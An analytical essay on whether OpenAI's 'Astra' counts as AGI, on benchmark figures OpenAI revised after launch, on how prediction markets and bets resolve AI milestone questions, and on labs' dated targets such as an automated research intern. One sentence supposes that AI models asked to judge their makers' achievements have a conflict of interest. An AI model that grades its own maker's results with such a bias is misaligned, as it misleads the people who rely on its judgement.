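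Better software has helped other models as well. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in ordinary testing, cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. Clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently, and a harness can include a lot of human ingenuity. Still, if an older model can finish these games with the right software, it is hard to argue that finishing them shows AGI has arrived.

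ARC Prize called Astra's results "a major milestone" and a step change, but declined to call Astra an AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only some of that ability, because they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and the real world is much messier. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. This is probably the closest anyone has come to stating a test of AGI that Astra failed. But ARC Prize stated it in the same post as the result, and solving the games would be necessary for AGI, not sufficient.

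### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. It first told Fortune that the cause was a software bug, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that several of those figures had changed in the meantime. Most have since changed back.

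| Score | First version | After republication | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |

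Astra's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6%, but the score OpenAI reported for Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78.0% in an afternoon and later returned to 87.8%. Astra's lead therefore doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 before returning to 9.8. A forecasting question on whether Fable 5.1 would score at least 80% according to OpenAI would have resolved Yes at lunchtime, No by the evening and Yes again the next day.

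But some changes made Astra look less impressive by comparison. OpenAI raised the scores of two Claude models on a health benchmark, Fable 5.1 by 1.5 points and Opus 5 by 1.9. Sol's score on recent software flaws also rose.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test under different conditions and publishing the best result. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was less concerned. He said that settings normally keep changing in the last days before a launch, but that companies should report what they changed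 when they revise a score.

One change looks like choosing the best of several runs. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published post gives 99.9%. ARC Prize's results for the adapter were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably swapped one run for another. The difference is trivial, and OpenAI discloses in the post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The other changes look more like confusion than a plan to inflate the scores, since a company with such a plan would be unlikely to have restored so many of the old numbers. But many people read the post on launch day, when its figures showed Astra with twice the lead in mathematics that OpenAI now reports.

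None of these revisions affects the case for or against AGI very much, but they are a good reason not to base any claim on a difference of a few points between scores a lab calculated itself.

### The AGI Society's comparison

Brockman and Huang gave no definition or test of AGI. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper compares what outsiders knew about Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

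Many different tests of AGI have been proposed. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain. The coffee test requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether a system can do ordinary human jobs, resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Newer tests include DeepMind's levels and a list of ten tasks from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage specified that success on at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

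The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test of AGI, and that nobody had tried many of the proposed tests on Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The Astra results it had came mostly from ARC Prize and OpenAI's launch table.

Passing one of these tests might not change many minds. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery said that AI had obviously learned to talk like a human long ago, and few people took that as the arrival of AGI. The list from Marcus and Brundage is more useful for settling arguments because they fixed both the tasks and the pass mark beforehand.

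The society also warns against giving one system credit for what another did. Within days of the launch, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger model that OpenAI had not released found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The result is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but if it counts towards AGI, most of the credit should go to the stronger model.

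### The case for saying yes

One argument for calling Astra an AGI is its breadth. Brockman bases his argument on computer use. He told Stratechery that in 2015 OpenAI already imagined an AI that could help with any task by seeing a screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Until recently, an AI could use a program only if somebody had written a connector for it, but an AI that uses programs the way people do can work with almost any of them. According to Axios, OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city and draft a tax return, each in ordinary software or from an ordinary form. Hardly any human could do all of that and also help prove, as Astra did, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, down from the previous record of 240.

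Supporters can also point out that Astra learns. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and Astra worked out their rules in fewer moves than most people who finished them. If critics object that Astra needed a special harness, supporters can reply that human players, like Astra with that harness, remember their earlier thinking as they play. A person who had to forget everything after each move, apart from a page of notes, would probably play much worse. On this view, the standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other, but the special harness is fairer for comparing a model with a person.

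Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, but a definition of AGI that allows no gaps would exclude most people. Many adults can't swim or ride a bicycle, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

This case is reasonable, and Brockman claimed little more than that. Its main weakness is that it applies almost as well to other systems. Claude Opus 5 is close behind Astra at using a computer, and the internal model that found the Navier–Stokes proof is stronger than Astra. Someone who cares mostly about breadth might pick a much earlier model than either. The argument therefore better supports the claim that AGI is arriving around now than the claim that it arrived with Astra.

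Brockman's remark about "most people's AGI threshold" may be his easiest claim to check. A pollster could show a few thousand people what Astra does well and badly, and ask whether they would call it AGI. Their answers would depend on what each of them means by the term, but Brockman's claim also depends on those individual definitions.

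## How do forecasting questions settle whether a milestone has happened?

Brockman could let his listeners decide whether Astra was an AGI, but the people who resolve forecasting questions have to answer Yes or No. In June 2026, traders on Polymarket had already bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year. The answer to such a question depends a great deal on how it was worded.

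### Questions about announcements

Polymarket's question resolves Yes if OpenAI, or an official representative, "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence", according to the rules reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). The rules don't define AGI, so nobody has to test a model to resolve the question.

The rules also don't define "official representative" or "announces", which makes it unclear how to treat some statements OpenAI's staff have already made. In September 2023, Altman, who can speak for OpenAI, wrote on Reddit that AGI had been achieved internally, then added that he was joking. In December 2024, Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI. A sensible resolver would reject Altman's statement because he wasn't serious and Kazemi's because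 he wasn't speaking for OpenAI, but would have to rely on common sense as well as the rules.

The question resolves mainly on official information from OpenAI, but also on "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules don't cover what happens if the two disagree, which could matter for Astra. The Next Web put "Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived" in its headline. The next day, Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, wrote that OpenAI "did not officially declare that it had built AGI". Three months earlier, ClearMarket, which grades prediction markets on how clearly they can be resolved, had given this market a C, partly because its rules don't cover conflicting sources.

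A Yes share pays $1 if the question resolves Yes and nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to Yes. On June 3, 2026, the price was 12 cents. The market was small, with 504 traders and about $78,000 in total trading around that time, according to Struct. An identically worded question about 2025 had attracted $358,000 in trading, and Yes shares sold for a tenth of a cent in the last trades Struct lists.

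Kalshi's shorter version resolves Yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI", according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. The rules don't mention representatives or news reports. In spring 2026, traders put the chance of a Yes at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The Information had earlier reported odds of 11% to 15% across the two platforms for an announcement in the following year.

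These prices reflect the probability that OpenAI announces AGI in the required words, not the probability that it builds AGI. Suppose traders see a 60% chance that OpenAI will have built AGI by some date, a 50% chance that it will say so in the required words if it has, and a 5% chance that it will announce AGI without having built it. The market should then trade at about 35%. Altman has called AGI an irrelevant marketing term, so there is a real chance that OpenAI never formally uses the word.

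Manifold and Metaculus both had questions on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5, which it released on August 7, 2025, was AGI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* required a statement "on release" and resolved No the next day. The Metaculus question allowed OpenAI 30 days to make the claim and also resolved No. If OpenAI had made the claim two weeks after the release, the Metaculus question would have resolved Yes, while the Manifold question would still have resolved No.

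The Manifold question counted press releases, blog posts and "statements from key executives" as official communications. If someone had asked the same question about Astra, Brockman's remarks would have come close to settling it. The table applies that wording and two others to his remarks.

| Question | What must happen | Do Brockman's remarks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, on any company | The company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI | No |
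| Polymarket, on OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Probably not, but traders could dispute it |
| Manifold's GPT-5 question, with Astra substituted | OpenAI states on release that the model has achieved AGI, and executives' statements count | Probably |

Kalshi's rules are the easiest to apply. They exclude phrases such as "near-AGI". When a reporter asked Brockman for a formal declaration, he gave a personal opinion instead, and his phrase "AGI era" describes a period rather than a product.

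A Polymarket trader betting on Yes could argue that the president of OpenAI is an official representative, that he said "I think we're there" at an official briefing, and that journalists reported it as a claim of AGI. A trader betting on No could reply that the president left the decision to his audience and so didn't announce anything. The second argument seems stronger, but the first doesn't seem absurd.

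The Manifold question requires OpenAI to "state" that the model has achieved AGI, and it lists executives' statements as one way to do so, so it matters much less that Brockman was giving his own view. A strict resolver might still choose No because he called it "reasonable" to describe Astra as the first AGI, which is weaker than describing it that way himself.

A forecaster who had predicted the whole briefing word for word could therefore have lost money on one platform and won it on another.

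### Questions about capabilities

Metaculus has two well-known questions that depend mainly on what an AI can do, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other about the first "general" one. The "weakly general" question, which dates from 2020, requires a single system to do four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

| Task in the "weakly general" question | Status |
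|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed, and the contest no longer runs |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Generally treated as met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | Met in ability, though the training data may be a problem |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Not met in February 2026 |

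A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "the lamp didn't fit in the box because it was too small", "it" must mean the box. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four tasks as done, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain News.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025, when the forecasters' median was still July 2031. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges chatted with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. It last ran in 2019, and nobody ever won the silver medal.

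The weakly general question can still be settled now that the contest has ended, because it needs only a test of the same type. To decide what counts as the same type, Metaculus' administrators looked at old transcripts, saw that the judges had asked hard questions, and concluded that the test should be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted with GPT-4.5 for five minutes took it for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. That result may not meet Metaculus' standard, because the judges were students and paid online participants, though most people would call it passing a Turing test. A separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, covers the same criterion, and its 791 forecasters gave a 60% chance.

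The SAT requirement has aged differently. The 75th percentile was a score of 600 in 2016, which is trivial for models that now prove new theorems. But some copies of the question also require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. This was a sensible precaution in 2020, though a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten, and outsiders usually can't check. Read strictly, the clause might disqualify every leading model for a reason that has little to do with mathematical ability.

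*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which the player has to collect keys and avoid traps for a long time before scoring much. Other AI programs have played it very well, but only after far more than 100 hours of practice. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that a current model might do so within 100 hours. But a model that has read dozens of walkthroughs would have an advantage that probably wasn't intended, and it isn't clear whether playing well with that help would count as learning the game.

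The four abilities also have to belong to one "unified" system, a requirement meant to exclude a set of specialised programs combined for the purpose. The question suggests that a unified system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game while playing. A general model that plays through a simple harness would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether it would if the harness contained a separate program for finding routes between rooms.

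This question is mainly about capability. A direct demonstration can resolve it, but so can a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Brockman's remarks wouldn't help resolve it, because he said nothing about its four tasks.

In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the distribution running from September 2026 to November 2029. The forecast had been October 18, 2025 when someone created the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, so it moved back by almost two years even though AI improved enormously in the meantime. One likely reason is that few people at the leading labs have any reason to spend time on the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so forecasters are partly predicting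 when someone will work on it. A trader on the Manifold market bet on No because of that game and the unified-system requirement.

Metaculus' question on general AI is more demanding:

- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, and both sides can send text, images and audio. One such test is enough, provided that Metaculus' administrators consider it well designed, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki.
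- Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car.
- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it must average at least 90% and score at least 75% in every subject.
- On the interview-level problems of the programming benchmark APPS, it must get at least 90% right at the first attempt.

The system must again be unified. The Turing test and the model car remain the main obstacles. Current models can almost certainly solve the programming problems, but labs seldom report APPS results any more. Leading models have averaged more than 90% on MMLU for some time, but the question also requires at least 75% in every subject, including virology. Aryo Gema and colleagues found in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they analysed contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, so a system with perfect knowledge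 of virology could fail this part.

The median Metaculus forecast for general AI was November 8, 2030, with the middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036. Even this question may not be strict enough for some people. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the creator will decide, after the Metaculus question resolves, whether the system that met its criteria feels like an AGI. The market's probability of "too weak" was 76%, though only seven people had traded.

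### Who decides

Question writers on Manifold often resolve their own questions, which works well as long as they stay active and people trust them. The creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, so the traders had to discuss what to do with the market. One proposal was to copy the result of *AGI When?*, which depends on a high-quality adversarial Turing test. That would have been reasonable, but people who had bet under one definition would have been paid under another.

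Some questions depend on the judgment of experts whom nobody has appointed. The "weak AGI" market on Manifold required agreement by "industry experts", and one trader declined to bet on those terms because they thought such experts were biased. It is better to appoint a panel. Many of the questions in *long list of ai questions* resolve according to the best estimate of a resolution council, which makes it possible to ask about things that nobody can measure exactly, such as when an AI could automate 65% of current labour. However, forecasters then also have to predict the council's judgment. AI models could do some of the judging too. *hurtling through 2026* consulted Sol and Fable on whether various predictions about AI had come true. This takes little effort, but the models have a conflict of interest when they judge their own makers' achievements.

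On Kalshi, where a staff member decides the outcome, the main danger is a clear rule that gives the wrong answer. Scott Alexander gives an example on Astral Codex Ten, a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The rules said that Kalshi would use the figure published by a major news source. The New York Times published a number within minutes, without describing it as preliminary, and reported a higher one the next day. Kalshi followed its rules and paid the traders who had bet on the first number, so those who had predicted the audience correctly lost. A question about a benchmark score could also resolve incorrectly if it uses the first figure a lab publishes, since OpenAI changed several of its figures within hours of launching Astra.

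On Polymarket, someone from an approved list proposes an answer, which stands unless another person disputes it. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their stake to the winners. This rewards voting with the majority, which gives voters a reason to choose the true answer if they expect others to do the same. But a voter who believed that Brockman had announced AGI, and expected 80% of the votes to go to No, would do better to vote No.

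The system usually works, but Astral Codex Ten describes one breakdown, over whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. In February 2025 the voters decided that an apparent agreement didn't count. The next month, some traders who held Yes shares pushed for a new vote when Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched the recommendation to Yes. The final vote was 99% Yes, although there was no more of a deal than there had been in February.

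Alexander recounts four notable complaints, compared with roughly a thousand markets a month on Polymarket and close to five thousand on Kalshi. This suggests that scandals are rare, but most disputes never become famous, so it is hard to say how often they happen.

Even an exact dispute rate for all markets would be a poor guide to how often questions about AGI are disputed. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's trading volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and people seldom disagree about who won a match. Suppose that 5,900 of 6,000 markets concern scores and prices, and one in a thousand of those leads to a dispute. If the other 100 concern vague events and 20 of them lead to a dispute, the overall rate is about 0.4%. Using that rate for a vague question would understate the chance of a dispute by a factor of nearly fifty.

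### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Even when the facts are reasonably clear, the answer can depend on the question's conditions. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said the model worked under the students' time limits, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

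OpenAI arranged the grading itself. Three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof, and OpenAI counted a score only once they all agreed. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini Deep Think had also scored 35 points, and that the Olympiad's coordinators had marked its solutions the same way they marked the students'.

The difference mattered because the cutoff for gold was exactly 35. Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the Olympiad has an official marking guideline that isn't available to outsiders, and that losing one point would have turned OpenAI's gold into silver. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it gives little reason to think the score was wrong. OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check whether they should have lost a point, and the official result for a rival system made a gold-level score much more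 believable.

In 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, published their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to a harder condition, that an AI would solve the most difficult problem in one of the contests, which is usually problem six. A separate proposal, the IMO Grand Challenge, required an open-source system that wrote its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

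| Condition | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score, on any competent grading | Yes | Yes |
| Gold-level score, graded by the Olympiad | No | Yes |
| Solves the hardest problem | No | No |
| Open-source system with proofs in Lean | No | No |

The headline "AI wins gold at the Olympiad" could fit any of these rows. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks public predictions about AI, counts the gold-medal forecast as a hit and cites Google DeepMind's score, which avoids the argument about OpenAI's graders. The condition about the hardest problem was met a year later. According to *hurtling through 2026*, the systems that won gold in 2025 all failed on problem 6, but several systems got full marks in July 2026.

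The wording of a deadline could also have changed the answer. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its title originally said "by 2025", but changed to "by the end of 2025" for clarity on July 25, 2024. On the same day, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points at the 2024 Olympiad, one point short of gold. If "by 2025" had meant "before 2025 begins", AI's gold at the 2025 Olympiad would have come too late to count.

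The resolver of a question that closed on July 20, 2025 would have had only OpenAI's own grading to use. The resolver would have had to either trust a company with a stake in the result or reject its claim and give an answer that looked wrong the next day.

### Two bets

People who bet against each other have the same difficulties, and Scott Alexander ran into several. In June 2022, image generators could draw a cat or a top hat but often put the hat on the wrong head. Alexander bet a reader $100 that this would change within three years. They agreed on five prompts, including an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten attempts. They also named a judge in case they disagreed.

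Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen didn't generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers objected that several details were wrong or doubtful, and Alexander withdrew the claim. The bet was settled in his favour only in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the scenes convincingly. He was right about the technology, but in 2022 he had changed the task and judged the result himself, as labs sometimes do.

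The terms were good for such an informal bet, but they measured whether a model could ever get a picture right, not whether it usually did. A model that draws each scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 77% chance of managing that for three or more of the five prompts. Alexander would probably have won with such a model. To measure reliability, the bet should have required, say, seven correct pictures out of ten.

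The ten-task list from Marcus and Brundage is also the basis of a bet they made at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. A dispute over one task won't affect the outcome if AI clearly succeeds at the other nine.

Seven of the tasks are fairly concrete, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, and converting written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three require books of Pulitzer quality, screenplays of Oscar quality, and scientific discoveries of Nobel quality. Brundage wins only if AI succeeds at eight of the ten, so at least one success must come from those three, and people disagree about such things every year when the actual prizes are announced. The precise threshold therefore leaves in place much of the vagueness it was supposed to limit.

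### What to fix beforehand

The last prediction in the October 2026 edition of the annual *State of AI Report* is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report gives no definition of AGI by which to grade this prediction. The expert panel LEAP defines AGI as a system that surpasses top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The panel's median date is 2050. The two forecasts appear to be 23 years apart, but nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from different expectations about AI rather than different meanings of "AGI".

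LEAP's definition is much better, though a resolver would still need to know who measures the 90%. A question about a milestone should settle at least the following before anyone forecasts it:

- *The event.* Either a lab says something or a system does something. If both matter, it is better to ask two questions than to combine them.
- *The words and the speaker.* For an announcement, the rules should say whether an executive's personal opinion counts, and give examples of phrases that do and don't qualify.
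- *The test.* For a capability, this means the version of the benchmark, the harness, the number of attempts, the pass mark and who does the grading.
- *Which evidence wins.* Official statements and news reports can conflict, and so can a score and its correction. A short delay before resolution would have fixed both the Oscars market and an Olympiad question that closed a day too early.
- *The deadline*, including the time zone, and whether "by 2027" includes 2027.
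- *A resolver and a substitute*, in case the person leaves or has a stake in the outcome.
- *What happens to partial success.* The *State of AI Report* judged that two of its ten predictions from the year before came true, five partly did and three did not. Depending on what one does with the middle group, its success rate is anywhere from 20% to 70%. Lee notes that the report grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not on the easiest one.

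A vague question can be impossible to resolve, but Metaculus' questions show that an exact one can slowly come to measure something nobody cares about, such as whether anyone has tested a frontier model on an Atari game from 1984. It would help if question writers stated in advance what replaces a test that disappears or turns out to be defective. For example, an extra clause in the question about the virology exam could have allowed the resolver to leave out exam items with a wrong answer in the key.

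## How often do labs reach the dated targets they set themselves?

A lab that announces a target with a date usually also judges whether it met the target. The best recent example is OpenAI's "automated research intern". OpenAI set the target in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026, and announced on September 6, 2026 that it had succeeded.

### What was the research intern supposed to do?

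Altman introduced the target in a livestream, saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He hoped these goals would be clearer than AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would build an automated researcher and "define what that means" instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

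OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. That description gives the intern's purpose but doesn't define how much acceleration is significant, so even someone with full knowledge of the outcome couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met the target.

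In spring 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. In the April podcast *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), the host asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had built one. He answered that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work "mostly autonomously" or in how specific its instructions have to be. He didn't expect a system that year that people could simply tell to improve a model's capabilities. But he thought OpenAI had most of the pieces for one that could carry out a particular idea, such as a different way to run an evaluation.

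OpenAI's announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| Date | What the intern would do | How independently |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Assist with research at the level of an intern and speed it up significantly | Not specified |
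| March 2026 | Tasks that take a person a few days | "Autonomous" |
| April 2026 | Specific technical ideas that a researcher supplies | "Mostly autonomously", for less time than a full researcher |
| September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks, including some that take a few days | "Under human direction" |

Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the verdict. OpenAI did do all four, but it didn't invent the whole definition in September. The task length had been public for almost six months, and "well-defined" fits what Pachocki said in April about specific ideas.

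The autonomy requirement got weaker. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new training method, which would normally take her three days. The agent might return a correct result. Or she might check on it six times, notice it is using the wrong data, and tell it to start again. The agent has worked under human direction in both cases, but it has worked mostly autonomously only in the first.

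### Did OpenAI show that it had one?

Most of the figures in the announcement show how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

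OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread this as a measure of output, writing that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day that humans work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns against reading the figure as three additional researchers.

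OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The text gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, although the definition specifically includes them.

On November 18, OpenAI published more figures on how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them.

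| Time the task would take a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, although some of it may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. In October, doubling the length of a task reduced the success rate by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. If that pattern continued for two more doublings, agents would finish about 20% of tasks that take two to four working days without help. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because researchers don't choose which tasks to delegate at random.

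Success also depends on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI could therefore reach very different conclusions about its intern depending on which tasks it assigns.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, which is only two working days.

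OpenAI still has a reasonable case. Human interns work under supervision, and one correction from a colleague in a day's work wouldn't normally count as failure. The word "intern" implied that someone else would choose the problems. By that standard, success with some help matters more than success alone, and an agent that finishes one multi-day task in five by itself might finish many more with a few corrections. OpenAI also published the figure on interventions, even though it made the announcement look weaker.

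The agents may even do some things one wouldn't expect of an intern. In November, researchers at OpenAI said that its coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, The Rundown AI reports. The same interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents would be as productive as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But people are bad at estimating this. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

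On balance, the announcement is a narrowed match. The system needs human direction for most of its longer tasks, so it doesn't meet the spring description of "autonomous" or "mostly autonomous". It may well meet the September definition, which sets no minimum success rate and so requires only a handful of successes on multi-day tasks. OpenAI says its measurements show it reached the goal, but readers have to trust it about the tasks that matter most. The announcement can't be judged against the October 2025 livestream alone, because the livestream included no test for "intern-level".

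### Would AI write 90% of code by September 2025?

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic, and most people understood him to mean code in general.

In September 2025, AI was not writing 90% of the world's code. The next month, Amodei said that his prediction had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Some critics saw this as a refusal to admit a mistake. A kinder interpretation is that he had been describing what he saw at Anthropic and spoke too loosely. But forecasters could not have known from his original words that only a few companies counted.

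Even for one company, it isn't clear what the percentage measures. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines in a week and an AI writes 900, of which the programmer discards 800. The AI wrote 90% of all the lines but only 50% of those kept. A lab that counted every line would report that it had met the target, while one that counted only finished software would report that it was only halfway to full automation.

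The second half of the forecast came due in March 2026. In April, Pachocki said that OpenAI was using Codex for "the majority of actual coding". That was a big change from a year earlier, but it fell short of "essentially all", even though OpenAI was one of the companies where AI coding had advanced furthest. A share of 90% is easy to believe at the leading labs, where AI now writes most of the code, but there is no comparable count for everyone else.

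Amodei was therefore right about the direction but too early about the date, at least for code in general. His first forecast failed as originally worded. It counts as a narrowed match only if one accepts the later restriction to certain companies and takes Amodei's word for their numbers.

A lab whose AI writes nearly all its code may still not do research much faster. In an example from the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, who works at METR, researchers spend half their time coding and half on things that AI can't speed up, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output. They might also use AI-written code to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The share of code that AI writes is thus a poor measure of how fast a lab is improving its models.

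### What an outsider found at Anthropic

METR tried to measure that speed directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

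METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

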